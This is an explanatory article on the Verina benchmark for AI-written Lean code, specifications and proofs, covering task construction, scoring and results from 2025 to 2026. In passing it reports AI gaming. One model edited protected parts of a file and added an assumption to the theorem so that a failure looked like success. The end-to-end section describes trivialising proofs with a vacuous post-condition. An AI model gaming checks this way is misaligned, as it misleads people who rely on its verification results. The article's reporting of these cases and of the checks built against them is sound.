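# Verina: a benchmark for AI-written code with machine-checked proofs in Lean

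## Proving programs correct, and the 189 tasks released in May 2025

Verina (Verifiable Code Generation Arena) is a set of 189 small programming tasks that measures whether a language model can write a program, formally specify what it should do, and prove that it meets the specification. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley and at FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory, released it in May 2025. The motivation given in *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) is that models write a growing share of commercial code, that this code often contains bugs, and that finding them takes human review. Formal verification, which means mathematically proving that a program does what it should, could replace part of that review, but its cost has mostly confined it to safety-critical systems. It could be used more widely if models learn to write proofs as cheaply as they write code. The final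 version of *VERINA* appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

### Tests and proofs

Programmers usually check a program by running it on a few inputs and comparing the outputs with the right answers. This catches many bugs, but it doesn't show what the program does on any other input. In *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues calculate that a program that fails on one input in ten thousand has a (1 − 0.0001)^k chance of passing tests on k randomly drawn inputs, which is still about 90% for k = 1,000.

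Testers do better than random sampling because they target the cases where programs tend to break, as the paper acknowledges. But they can only target cases they think of. The binary search in Java's standard library found the middle of a range by adding the two ends and halving the sum. On a large enough array, the sum exceeded the largest number the integer type could hold, and the search failed. The bug survived for nearly a decade because no test used an array that large.

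A proof covers all inputs at once, just as algebra shows that (a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b² without trying out numbers. To prove a program correct, one first needs a specification, which defines "correct" using a pre-condition and a post-condition. The pre-condition is what must be true of the inputs before the program runs (for example, the list is not empty). The post-condition is how the output must relate to the inputs (for example, the output is the largest element of the list). A program meets its specification if, for every input that satisfies the pre-condition, the output satisfies the post-condition.

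Lean 4 is both a programming language and a proof assistant, so one file can hold a program, its specification and the proof. People and models mostly write Lean proofs with tactics, which are short commands such as `simp`, which simplifies a statement using known equations. Lean expands the tactics into a complete chain of inferences, and a small program called the kernel checks each one. The kernel rejects any false step, so nobody has to trust the tactics or whoever chose them. Lean also lets users write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, but Verina counts any proof that contains it as a failure.

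A computer can check a proof mechanically, but no mechanical method can find one in every case. Results by Turing (1937) and Rice (1953) imply that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it behaves correctly. A program may therefore be correct even if a model fails to find a proof.

A proof also holds only for the specification as written and for the program as Lean represents it. Verina's tasks mostly use Lean's ordinary integers, which have no largest value. A proof of binary search using these integers would have succeeded without catching the Java overflow bug.

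### The removeElement task

Ye and colleagues illustrate the format with an easy task. Its plain-English description asks for a function that removes the element at a given position from an array of integers. Elements before that position stay where they are, and those after it move one place to the left.

The reference code, the benchmark's own solution, is a single line, `s.eraseIdx! k`, which calls a function from Lean's library. The line above it declares three inputs: an array of integers `s`, a natural number `k`, and `h_precond`, a proof that `s` and `k` satisfy the pre-condition. Lean functions can take proofs as arguments, so a caller of `removeElement` has to supply this proof.

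The pre-condition is `k < s.size`. Lean counts positions from 0, so an array of five elements has positions 0 to 4. The pre-condition doesn't need to exclude negative positions because `k` is a natural number, which cannot be negative.

The post-condition joins three clauses with "and" (∀ means "for all", and → means "implies"):

- `result.size = s.size - 1`. The result is one element shorter than the original.
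- `∀ i, i < k → result[i]! = s[i]!`. At every position before `k`, the result has the same element as the original.
- `∀ i, i < result.size → i ≥ k → result[i]! = s[i + 1]!`. From position `k` onwards, the result has the element that used to stand one place further right.

Leaving out one of these clauses would let incorrect programs meet the specification. For example, without the clause about shifted elements, a program asked to remove position 2 from [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] could return [1, 2, 0, 0]. Lean would correctly accept a proof that this program meets the specification.

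The next part is the theorem, `removeElement_spec`: for every array `s`, every `k` and every proof of the pre-condition, the output of `removeElement` satisfies the post-condition. The paper prints `sorry` in place of the proof to save space. A real proof would unfold the definitions, split the post-condition into its clauses, and prove each one using library facts about `eraseIdx!`.

The tests close the file. All of them use the array [1, 2, 3, 4, 5]:

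| Position k | Output | Kind of test | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | [1, 2, 4, 5] | positive | pre-condition and all clauses hold |
| 5 | none | negative | 5 is not smaller than the array's size |
| 2 | [1, 2, 4] | negative | two elements are gone instead of one |
| 2 | [2, 2, 4, 5] | negative | the element at position 0 has changed |
| 2 | [1, 2, 4, 4] | negative | position 3 should hold 5 |

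Each wrong output breaks exactly one clause of the post-condition. If a model writes a specification for this task and omits a clause, the specification will accept one of these wrong outputs, which reveals the omission.

### What earlier benchmarks lacked

By 2025, there were many benchmarks for code written by models. HumanEval and MBPP, both collections of short Python problems, had spurred much of the progress, but they contain no specifications or proofs. According to Ye and colleagues, verification benchmarks mostly covered one skill. DafnyBench, for programs in the verification language Dafny, tests only proofs. So does miniCodeProps, a set of 201 Haskell programs with their specifications, translated into Lean.

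Only two earlier projects covered code, specification and proof together: Dafny-Synthesis, with 50 human-written samples, and Clover, with 62. Both are small, and both require the model to produce the specification and proof in a single step, so a failure does not show which of the two it could not produce.

FVAPPS had the numbers, with 4,715 Lean programs. A language model had written its specifications in an automatic pipeline, however, and no human had checked them. A wrong specification can spoil a task in opposite ways. It may demand something the right program does not do, in which case no proof exists, or it may demand so little that the proof is trivial. Verina has about a twenty-fifth as many tasks, and people went through all of them by hand. (CLEVER, a similar Lean benchmark with 161 problems, came out in the same month.)

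### Lean instead of a solver

Clover and Dafny-Synthesis both use Dafny, which turns a program and its specification into logical formulas and passes them to an SMT solver. The solver searches for a proof automatically, so the programmer does not write it out. Verus does the same for Rust programs. When the solver can't find a proof, the programmer adds hints, especially loop invariants, which are statements that stay true on every pass through a loop.

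When this works, it saves a lot of labour. Ye and colleagues object that solvers handle only limited kinds of statement and behave as black boxes, so proofs can be brittle and failures are hard to diagnose. A Lean proof lays out its intermediate steps. If one fails, Lean reports where, and a model can use the message in its next attempt. Lean can also express more kinds of statement, such as those about functions that take other functions as inputs. Engineers already use Lean outside mathematics. Amazon Web Services uses it to verify Cedar, its language for access rules in cloud services, and a project called Aeneas translates Rust programs into Lean so that developers can prove things about them.

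A drawback of Lean is that the model has to write the proof itself, including steps that a solver would have found unaided. Verina's proof score therefore partly measures fluency in Lean. Ye and colleagues argue that their findings still apply to Dafny and Verus, because writing a good post-condition takes the same understanding in any syntax and solvers also need guidance on hard properties. This seems right for specifications but is less clear for proofs, and the paper has no measurements to settle it because it leaves the extension to Dafny or Verus for future work.

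### Where the tasks came from

The team translated 49 tasks from Dafny into Lean by hand, taking them from MBPP-DFY-50, a set of MBPP problems with verified Dafny solutions. Another 59 tasks came from CloverBench, the dataset of the Clover project. OpenAI's o3-mini translated these, with some of the hand-made translations as examples, and people inspected and corrected the output. Together these 108 easier tasks make up Verina-A.

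The 81 tasks of Verina-B began as student submissions in a course on theorem proving and program verification. The students picked problems from sites such as LeetCode, where programmers practise for job interviews, or from LiveCodeBench, a more challenging collection. They then formalised and solved the problems in Lean. The team chose the most suitable submissions and edited them.

| All 189 tasks | Median | Maximum |
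|---|---|---|
| Words in the description | 110 | 296 |
| Lines of code | 9 | 38 |
| Lines of specification | 4 | 62 |
| Positive tests | 5 | 13 |
| Negative tests | 12 | 27 |

The programs are small, with a median length of 6 lines in Verina-A and 16 in Verina-B. The median specification has 2 lines in Verina-A and 7 in Verina-B.

The public copy of the dataset on Hugging Face still uses the old labels "basic" and "advanced" for the two halves. Basic tasks include tripling an integer and finding the smaller of two numbers. Advanced tasks include finding the longest common subsequence of two arrays and calculating how much rainwater collects between walls of different heights. The labels reflect origin more than difficulty, so a simple palindrome check counts as advanced. Some problems appear more than once, so the number of distinct problems is somewhat below 189. Three students submitted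 the longest increasing subsequence, and the dataset includes all three versions. Moving the zeros in a sequence to the end appears once as a basic task and once as an advanced one.

### Quality checks

Some of the original descriptions were short and ambiguous, so Ye and colleagues rewrote them to specify the intent, the inputs and the output. At least two of the researchers reviewed each task. They added positive tests until the tests ran every line of the reference program. Lean has no robust tool for measuring line coverage, so the 100% figure comes from Python versions of the programs, some of which OpenAI's o4-mini wrote and a person then validated.

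The team made negative tests by altering each positive test in at least three ways so that it violated the pre-condition or the post-condition. Tasks with a yes-or-no answer are the exception, because they have only one possible wrong answer. The team confirmed that every reference specification accepts its positive tests, and that the reference code and specifications fail the negative ones.

Verina also deliberately uses specifications that cannot be run as programs. In some experiments the model is given the reference specification while it writes the code, and it could copy a runnable one as its answer. For example, the specification for the integer square root task says that r is the right answer for N if r² ≤ N and N < (r + 1)². This condition is enough to check a proposed r, but it contains no procedure for computing one.

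Some errors remained after manual review. In one task, on finding the first odd number in an array, the description specifies a pair made up of a yes-or-no value and a position, with −1 for "not found". But the function's signature and tests require Lean's optional number, which is either `none` or `some` position. A model is given the signature, so it can probably work out what to return.

Because the problems come from public sources, many of them may have been in models' training data. Ye and colleagues compared their Lean solutions with The Stack, a training dataset of about 550 million code files from GitHub, and found no shared 10-grams (runs of ten consecutive tokens). This is good evidence that the Lean code was new, though it covers only one dataset. The search did not cover the algorithms, many of which are textbook material. Ye and colleagues argue that familiarity with an algorithm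 evidently does not help models prove anything about it, since the models' proof scores were so low. That was a fair argument in 2025, but it depends on the scores staying low, and later models could have trained on Verina itself, which has been public since May 2025.

### The 46 reference proofs, and later corrections

The strongest check on a task is a proof that its reference code meets its reference specification. The team wrote such proofs for only 46 of the 189 tasks. For the other 143 they had tested that code and specification agree, and had not proved it. (Amrollahi and colleagues describe a reference proof as part of every Verina task, which is a mistake.)

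Ye and colleagues made reference proofs optional because Lean can check a model's proof without one. But a reference proof also shows that the theorem is true. If the code and specification disagree on an input that no test covers, the theorem is false and no model can prove it. This was a realistic possibility, since the median number of positive tests per task was five. The 46 human proofs average about 170 characters, so they probably belong to the easier tasks, where errors were least likely.

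Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) report in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* that automated provers exposed six faulty Verina tasks: two with wrong logic in the specification, two with a bug in the code and two with a missing pre-condition. The maintainers have since patched part of the dataset.

One task that changed is run-length encoding, which compresses a string by replacing each run of equal characters with the character and its count, so "aaab" becomes "a3b1". In an earlier copy of the dataset, the pre-condition was `True`, which admits any string. But if strings can contain digits, two different strings can have the same encoding. For example, "a1" and a run of 111 a's both become "a111". The current version has a nontrivial pre-condition, and its tests include strings with digits as inputs to reject.

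Contributors correct the dataset through pull requests, which are proposed edits to the project's public repository. The project's page in the Lean package index, Reservoir's *Verina*, lists Lean 4.18.0 as the default version, with a script for switching to 4.24.0. In early December 2026, Reservoir (2026) listed a single build, dated 17 August 2026 (commit 66b3ce5), with no version number. Two papers that report Verina scores may therefore have used slightly different tasks, and readers cannot tell unless the papers give the commit or download date.

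## How the tasks are scored, and what models achieved in 2025

In May 2025 the best model tested on Verina proved 3.6% of the theorems with one attempt each. Later systems have beaten this score and the others in the paper, on the same kinds of task and measure. From December 2025 onwards, provers and agents came close to solving the whole proof task. On specifications, the best 2025 model scored 52.3%, and Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) report 84.5% in *AuXSpec* for a model they trained for the purpose. On VeriContest, a later benchmark for verifying Rust programs, agents have proved every theorem at a median cost of about a dollar, according to *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026).

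### Code and proofs

In each of Verina's three basic tasks, the model gets a plain-English description and the function's signature. In CodeGen it writes the code, and in SpecGen it writes the pre-condition and post-condition. In ProofGen it also gets the code and the specification, and has to prove that the code meets the specification.

Code and proofs are easy to score. Generated code must compile in Lean and return the right output on every positive test. A proof needs no tests, because Lean either accepts or rejects it.

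The main measure is pass@1, the share of tasks solved with a single attempt. Ye and colleagues sampled five answers per task from each model and averaged over them to make the estimate steadier. Each prompt included two solved examples, which did not count towards the score. Two models built for theorem proving, Goedel Prover V2 and DeepSeek Prover V2, scored 0% with the standard prompts because they didn't follow the required output format, so the team switched to the prompt templates that came with those models.

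### When a specification counts as correct

Verina compares the programs that a model's specification accepts with those that the reference specification accepts. The same requirement can be stated in many ways, so a word-for-word comparison would reject good answers. Programs that the reference accepts count as correct. The model's specification must be sound, meaning it accepts only correct programs, and complete, meaning it accepts all of them.

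Let P and Q be the reference pre-condition and post-condition, P′ and Q′ the model's versions, x the inputs and y the output (∧ means "and"). The definitions are then:

| | Sound | Complete |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-condition | ∀x. P(x) → P′(x) | ∀x. P′(x) → P(x) |
| Post-condition | ∀x, y. P(x) ∧ Q′(x, y) → Q(x, y) | ∀x, y. P(x) ∧ Q(x, y) → Q′(x, y) |

On valid inputs, a post-condition is sound if it accepts only outputs that the reference accepts, and complete if it accepts all of them.

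A sound pre-condition accepts every input that the reference pre-condition accepts, and possibly more. A more permissive pre-condition makes the specification harder to meet, because a program has to handle more inputs correctly. A pre-condition that is too narrow lets a program meet the specification even if it fails on inputs it should handle. In the extreme case, the pre-condition `False` accepts no inputs, so every program meets the specification.

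In the `removeElement` task, the reference pre-condition is `k < s.size`. Ye and colleagues consider two wrong versions:

- `k < s.size - 1` is unsound. For an array of five elements it excludes k = 4, the last valid position. A program that fails whenever it has to remove the last element would still meet the specification.
- `k < s.size + 1` is incomplete. It admits k = 5, where there is nothing to remove. The post-condition would then demand an array of four elements that matches the original in all five positions, which the correct program cannot return.

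### The specification evaluator

The formulas cover all possible inputs, so only a proof can establish that one of them holds. The evaluator in the revised paper looks for a proof first and then falls back on testing:

1. It attempts to prove the formula for all inputs.
2. If that fails, it replaces the variables with the values from each test case. For many specifications the result is a statement that Lean can decide by calculation.
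3. Some formulas still contain a "for all" or a "there exists" after this step. A Lean tactic called `plausible` then generates many values for the remaining variables and looks for a counterexample. This is known as property-based testing.
4. If no step gives an answer, the evaluator returns "unknown".

The evaluator also tests the negation of each formula and keeps the more accurate of the two results.

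A post-condition is incomplete if it rejects the output of a positive test, and unsound if it accepts the wrong output of a negative test. In one task, the program has to add two numbers stored as lists of digits in reverse order. For this task, o4-mini's post-condition omitted the rule against leading zeros, and a negative test exposed the mistake because the post-condition accepted [2, 1, 0] as well as [2, 1] for the number 12.

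Another task asks for the smallest single-digit prime factor of n, or 0 if there is none. The reference answer for n = 0 is 0. The post-condition that o4-mini wrote allowed the answer 0 only if none of the primes 2, 3, 5 and 7 divides n, but they all divide 0. It therefore rejected the right answer, 0, which made it incomplete, and accepted 2, which made it unsound.

Negative tests can lower scores a lot. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a later benchmark for specifications of Rust programs, adding tests for soundness lowered GPT-5.3 Codex's pass@1 from 77% to 58% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 82% to 78%.

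The evaluator can't assess some good specifications. In one task, o4-mini had to specify the length of the longest increasing subsequence. It wrote that no increasing subsequence is longer than the result and that at least one has exactly that length. This is the textbook definition, but it refers to all possible lists of integers. Lean can't check them all and `plausible` couldn't usefully sample them, so the evaluator returned "unknown".

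### How reliable the evaluator is

A counterexample settles that a specification is wrong. Passing the tests does not settle that it is right.

Ye and colleagues could not require proofs, because the provers of the time settled under 4% of cases. Testing gave a pass in 41.6% to 51.0% of cases and left about 7% unknown. The team also checked a small sample of 20 disagreements by hand. CLEVER, by contrast, uses proofs to compare specifications. This gives more certainty about the answers that pass, but a model with a correct specification can still fail if it cannot prove that the specification matches the reference.

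The unknown results are concentrated among stronger models, whose post-conditions tend to have a more complicated logical structure. For o3, OpenAI's larger reasoning model, the evaluator found 57.1% of post-conditions complete and 2.3% incomplete, and could not decide 17.5%. The rest did not compile. If the passes were all correct, the true share of complete post-conditions was between 57.1% and 74.6%. The main scores count "unknown" as a failure, so they probably understate how well the stronger models performed.

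Later work gives some idea of how many errors tests miss. Wang and colleagues had models formalise 3,037 LeetCode problems and gave each a second, executable version of its post-condition, so that Lean could run every test. When they tried to prove that the two versions agreed, they found errors in 31 problems (1.0%), all of which had passed the tests and a review by language models. Human review of 300 problems found errors in 21 (7%). The problems and tests differ from Verina's, so the rates may not carry over, but they suggest that only a small share of specifications that pass a good test suite are wrong.

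A reported score can also mislead if it leaves out the pre-condition. In *Beyond Type-checking*, Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026) constructed a specification whose post-condition passed every positive and negative test, but whose pre-condition rejected every required input. This specification would get a perfect score if only post-conditions counted, but it would fail when Verina scored the complete specification, because its pre-condition is unsound.

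### The end-to-end task

Verina also combines the basic tasks. For example, a model gets the reference specification and writes both the code and the proof. In the end-to-end task, it gets only the description and the signature, and writes the code, the specification and the proof.

If the model only had to prove that its code met its own specification, it could make the proof trivial. It could write `True` as the post-condition, which accepts any output, or copy its code into the post-condition, so that the specification required whatever the program returns. Lean would rightly accept both proofs, but neither would show that the program does what the description asks.

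In the first version of the paper, the model wrote the code and the specification independently to prevent copying between them, but there was no check on whether the two came out equivalent anyway. In the revised version, the proof must show that the code satisfies the reference specification, which the model cannot weaken. This makes the score meaningful, but it works only in a benchmark, because a developer who asks a model for verified software usually has no reference specification.

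### Scores in the two versions of the paper

The first version covered nine models and the revised version twelve. The table shows pass@1 for the general-purpose model that each version puts forward as the best:

| | First version: o4-mini | Revised version: o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 61.4% | 72.6% |
| Specifications | 51.0% | 52.3% |
| Proofs | 3.6% | 4.9% |
| End to end | not reported | 3.2% |

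o4-mini's score for code is the same in both versions, so the improvement comes from testing another model. Goedel Prover V2, an open model with 32 billion parameters, did better on proofs, with 11.2% at the first attempt. Refinement, in which a model sees Lean's error messages and tries again, raised the best result to 20.1% after 64 rounds.

In the first version's detailed results, o4-mini solved 24 of 108 proof tasks in Verina-A (22.2%) and 5 of 81 in the harder Verina-B (6.17%) after 64 rounds of refinement. The first version also gives 22.2% as the proof success rate apparently for the whole benchmark, but the combined result is 29 of 189 tasks, or 15.3%. The revised paper's figure of 14.29% for o4-mini, from a comparison with a budget of 350,000 tokens, is close to that overall rate.

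### Why code and specifications failed

Most of the code that failed never ran. In the table, the last two columns give the reasons for failure on all 189 tasks:

| Model | Passed, Verina-A | Passed, Verina-B | Did not compile | Failed tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.9% | 68.4% | 25.8% | 1.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.0 | 78.5% | 51.4% | 30.6% | 2.7% |
| o4-mini | 68.7% | 51.9% | 34.1% | 4.5% |
| GPT 4.1 | 69.8% | 38.8% | 40.5% | 3.1% |
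| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.2% | 18.5% | 62.9% | 0.6% |

When o3's code compiled, it passed the tests about 98% of the time. The models seem to have found workable methods for most of the problems but had trouble writing them in Lean, a language with far less public code than Python. For instance, one task is to find the only number in a list that does not appear twice. o4-mini used a well-known method, combining all the numbers with bitwise XOR so that the pairs cancel out, but it called `Int.xor`, a function that doesn't exist in Lean's library.

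Some errors were in the algorithm. In a task about finding the next larger element in a list, o4-mini's code had to find a given number and then search to its right for a larger one. If the next element was not larger, the code reset the variable marking the number as found, so it missed larger elements further on.

Compilation was a smaller problem for pre-conditions, which are often one line long or just `True`. Only 6.2% of o3's pre-conditions failed to compile, compared with 23.1% of its post-conditions. (By 2026 this had improved: Nair and colleagues found that 91.5% of the specifications GPT-5.6 Sol wrote with Verina's prompts passed Lean's type checker.)

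The pre-conditions that compiled were more often too permissive (incomplete) than too narrow (unsound). o4-mini's were incomplete in 10.7% of cases and unsound in 0.6%. In the task about the next larger element, the description requires that neither list contain duplicates and that the first list be a subset of the second. o4-mini wrote `True`, which ignores both requirements. The prompt's instruction to make the pre-condition "as permissive as possible" may have encouraged this, but Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.0 got the same instruction and their pre-conditions were incomplete in under 4% of cases.

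Specifications were also much harder to write for Verina-B. The evaluator found 70.6% of o3's post-conditions complete on Verina-A and 39.5% on Verina-B. Part of the gap comes from unknown results, which made up 13.8% on Verina-A and 22.5% on Verina-B.

### Why proofs failed

Ye and colleagues sorted the proof failures of four models over up to 64 rounds of refinement. The table gives the three largest groups as shares of each model's failures. The last row adds up the paper's categories for unknown identifiers, tactics and constants.

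| Reason for failure | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT 4.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsolved goals | 0.6% | 77.6% | 38.2% | 13.1% |
| `sorry` and similar placeholders | 48.5% | 1.2% | 20.6% | 28.3% |
| Names that Lean does not know | 22.6% | 12.9% | 20.1% | 35.6% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly submitted proofs that ended with goals (statements Lean still needs a proof of) left over. Claude Sonnet 3.7 more often wrote `sorry`, especially on the harder tasks. `sorry` accounted for 30.5% of its failures on Verina-A and 71.4% on Verina-B. The paper classifies these cases as "cheat code usage", but also interprets them as the model acknowledging that it could not finish. The second description seems fairer, since `sorry` openly marks a gap.

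Many of the unknown names were lemmas or tactics that sounded plausible but did not exist. Better knowledge of Lean's library would have prevented these errors, although the proofs might still have failed later.

### Refinement and the proof found on attempt 24

Refinement helped because Lean's messages often show which step is missing. One Verina-B task is to remove every occurrence of a number, `target`, from a list. The code uses a recursive helper function, and the post-condition requires the result to equal `lst.filter (fun x => x ≠ target)`, the output of Lean's library function for filtering lists.

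o4-mini's first proof used induction: it tried to show that the claim holds for the empty list and continues to hold when the list gains an element. It left the details to the `simp` tactic, which could not complete them. By attempt 23, the model had moved the induction into a separate lemma about the helper function. This failed too, and the error message showed a goal containing "if x = target then … else …", which `simp` had not managed to simplify away.

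On attempt 24 the model added a case split on whether `x` equals `target`. The helper function and the filter both drop `x` if it does and keep it if it doesn't. `simp` could finish each case separately, and Lean accepted the proof.

An experienced Lean user would probably have tried the case split much earlier. Still, refinement did better than the same number of independent attempts without error messages. The gains were largest on easy tasks. o4-mini went from solving 8 tasks to 24 on Verina-A, but only from 1 to 5 on Verina-B.

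The proofs also got longer with more rounds. Successful proofs from a single attempt were about as long as the human-written ones, which average 170 characters. After 64 rounds, Gemini 2.5 Flash's successful proofs averaged more than 1,200 characters. The models often proved small intermediate facts step by step where a person would have used a library lemma or an automated tactic.

More elaborate search was not better in the one comparison that the paper makes. Copra is an agent framework in which a language model builds a proof through repeated interaction with the proof assistant. Ye and colleagues ran it with o4-mini and compared it with plain refinement at equal token budgets:

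| | Refinement | Copra |
|---|---|---|
| Solved with 50,000 tokens | 8.99% | 4.76% |
| Solved with 350,000 tokens | 14.29% | 7.94% |
| Average tokens per successful proof | 57,594 | 84,027 |

On Verina-B, refinement stalled at 3.70% and Copra at 1.23%. Ye and colleagues concluded that a bigger budget alone could not overcome gaps in the model's reasoning. That conclusion was reasonable for o4-mini with these two methods, but the comparison did not cover stronger models or other agent designs.

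### Specifications help with code, but code hardly helps with specifications

Ye and colleagues also tested adding reference material to the prompts. Models wrote correct code more often when they could see the reference specification. Seeing the reference code made little difference to their specifications, and sometimes made them worse.

Ye and colleagues suggest that a specification narrows down what the code must do, while code contains details that can distract the model from the requirement or lead it to write too strict a specification. They attribute the improvement in code to models understanding the specification, because the reference specifications cannot serve directly as programs. At least one can, though, because the `filter` expression in the list-removal task's post-condition already computes the answer. The specification may also help by showing the model some valid Lean,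 which could matter when most failed code does not compile. The experiment doesn't separate these effects.

The benefit also depended on the quality of the added code or specification. Performance generally fell when Ye and colleagues replaced the reference version with a model-written one.

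## December 2025 to 2026: near-complete proof scores and false theorems

On 3 December 2025, the company Harmonic announced that its prover Aristotle had settled 183 of Verina's 189 proof tasks, or 96.8%. Aristotle proved 160 of these theorems and showed that the other 23 were false, according to *Aristotle achieves SOTA 96.8% proof generation on VERINA* (Shanker, 2025), a post on the Lean community's forum. The best result in the original paper was 20.1%, after 64 rounds of refinement.

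### Aristotle's 160 proofs and 23 disproofs

To disprove one of these theorems, a prover needs a single valid input for which the reference code's output violates the post-condition. Such a counterexample means that the code or the specification is wrong, but it doesn't show which.

Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code* gives the example of a function that returns the k most frequent numbers in a list. Under the post-condition's tie rule, if two numbers appear equally often, the one that comes first in the list must also come first in the result. Aristotle's counterexample is the list [4, 1, 2, 1, 4] with k = 2. Both 4 and 1 appear twice, so the rule requires [4, 1], and the reference code returns something else. Harmonic blames the post-condition, but elsewhere in the post it describes the result as a proof that the algorithm has a bug. Either view is defensible, since changing the code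 or dropping the tie rule could repair the task.

The disproof ends with `native_decide`, a tactic that compiles the program and runs it on the chosen input. This makes the disproof slightly less secure than an ordinary proof, because it relies on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel, but anyone can repeat the calculation.

Some of the 160 proofs were difficult. In the longest increasing subsequence problem, for example, the post-condition lists every subsequence, keeps the strictly increasing ones and requires the result to be the greatest length among them. Aristotle had to prove that the reference algorithm always gives the same answer as this exhaustive search.

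The score depends on how one treats the disproofs:

| What counts | Tasks | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs and disproofs | 183 of 189 | 96.8% |
| Proofs, out of all tasks | 160 of 189 | 84.7% |
| Proofs, out of tasks not disproved | 160 of 166 | 96.4% |

A disproof is the right answer to a false theorem, so 96.8% is a fair measure of how many tasks Aristotle could settle. Verina's scoring doesn't count disproofs, so 84.7% is the closest equivalent to the 2025 scores. Because 23 of the theorems are false, no prover could have scored above 87.8% on that measure. Harmonic doesn't say how many attempts Aristotle had at each task, so its scores may not be pass@1.

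Harmonic was also reporting on its own product. When Sosso and colleagues ran Aristotle themselves, it proved only 132 of the 183 tasks they considered sound. A different version of Aristotle, fewer attempts or a different copy of the dataset could explain the gap.

### Claude Opus 4.5 with and without tools

General-purpose models were still poor at the proof task when they had only Lean's error messages to work with. In January 2026, Zhang's *Running Claude Opus 4.5 on the Verina Benchmark* gave Anthropic's new model up to 16 rounds of refinement per task. It solved 10%, according to *WybeCoder* (Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues, 2026). The specialised provers of 2025 had scored 11% at their first attempt, so Opus 4.5 was further behind them than Zhang thought. Zhang believed they had needed 64 rounds to reach that score, and so considered the results roughly level.

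One of its failures was on a very simple program, which adds 3 to the element at position 4 of an array and sets the element at position 7 to 516. Opus 4.5 could not find a Lean proof that these two elements change as described and the others stay the same. An SMT solver can prove this kind of theorem without help, and Zhang asks whether Lean is the best choice for verifying generated code.

The same model did far better with more tools. In a preliminary experiment, Sosso and colleagues gave several provers the reference code and specification for the 183 tasks, without the English descriptions. Two of the provers were agents running Opus 4.5:

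- Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could inspect Lean's goals and error messages and search its library.
- Numina-Lean-Agent, which builds on Claude Code, could also search the library by meaning, draft informal proofs and consult a "discussion partner".

Both agents had three independent attempts per task. Kimina-Prover, a model trained to write whole proofs, had one attempt per task and received no error messages. The researchers also tried `grind`, an automated Lean tactic that doesn't use a language model.

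| Prover | Verina-A (106 tasks) | Verina-B (77 tasks) | All 183 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numina-Lean-Agent | 102 | 57 | 159 (86.9%) |
| Claude Code | 96 | 40 | 136 (74.3%) |
| Aristotle | 89 | 43 | 132 (72.1%) |
| Kimina-Prover | 31 | 3 | 34 (18.6%) |
| `grind` | 31 | 2 | 33 (18.0%) |

The extra attempts can't account for most of the difference from Zhang's result, since three attempts that each solved a different 10% of the tasks would have solved only 30% in total. `grind`, a single tactic, proved more theorems than any model in the original paper did at its first attempt. Some of Verina's proofs were evidently hard for the 2025 models because the models weren't good at using Lean's tools, not because the proofs required much reasoning.

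### Aleph and EasyProver

In May 2026, the company Logical Intelligence reported that its prover, Aleph, had scored 100% on Verina. It first made the claim in *Aleph Reaches State‑of‑the‑Art Across the Leading Formal Reasoning Benchmarks* (2026) and repeated it six days later in *Aleph Prover Tops Leading Formal Reasoning Benchmarks* (2026). According to a footnote in the second announcement, Verina has no public leaderboard, and the benchmark's authors independently confirmed the result.

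Aleph can't have proved all 189 theorems in the form Harmonic found them, because 23 of them were false. Logical Intelligence may have counted disproofs as successes, used a corrected dataset or let Aleph write its own code. The announcements compare Aleph's 100% with Aristotle's 96.8% but don't give the number of proofs, disproofs or attempts, so the comparison is hard to interpret.

In October 2026, a team mostly from Amazon Web Services reported a clearer result in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026). Their system, EasyProver, settled all 189 tasks "by proof or refutation" using Anthropic's Fable 5 model without further training. An agent working on a theorem can give a lemma or an alternative strategy to child agents, which can delegate in turn. Each child starts with an empty context and returns only what it found,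 such as a finished lemma or a counterexample, so its failed attempts don't fill the parent's context. Up to 64 agents can run at once, and the hardest proofs across all the benchmarks used more than 300 agents in total.

EasyProver's agents can edit only the proof, and a separate program recompiles the finished file and rejects any `sorry` or unapproved axiom. Such checks are necessary. When Sosso and colleagues tested Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, on another benchmark, it often edited parts of the file it was supposed to leave alone. Sometimes it added an assumption to the theorem it had to prove, which made a failure look like a success.

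### Writing the code as well as the proof

Several researchers have also used Verina for vericoding, in which the model gets the formal specification and writes both the code and the proof. The most detailed results come from *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026), an MIT master's thesis that covers Verina's 189 specifications and 234 from two other collections.

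Yao first reran the method of an earlier vericoding study. Each model had five attempts, saw its last failed file and Lean's error messages, and answered without a separate reasoning phase. Yao then turned the models into agents. They could reason before answering, kept the whole conversation in view and could search Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. The agents had a budget of 10 calls to the model, which Yao later raised to 50 for four of them. The table shows the results on Verina:

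| Model | Five attempts, no reasoning | Agent, 10 calls | Agent, 50 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 21.7% | 60.3% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.0% | 38.1% | 57.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.3% | 30.7% | not run |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.8% | 24.9% | 40.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.5% | 17.5% | not run |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.0% | 11.1% | 25.4% |

The setup made a much bigger difference than a newer model did. With the old method, GPT-5.4 solved 24.6% of all 423 tasks, against 22.5% for GPT-5 in the earlier study. As an agent with 10 calls, it solved 60.3%, although it submitted code to Lean only about 3.5 times per task and spent most of its calls on searches. Yao added reasoning, the continuous conversation and library search at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. The model also mattered, since GPT-5.4-mini did worse with 50 calls than GPT-5.4 did with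 10.

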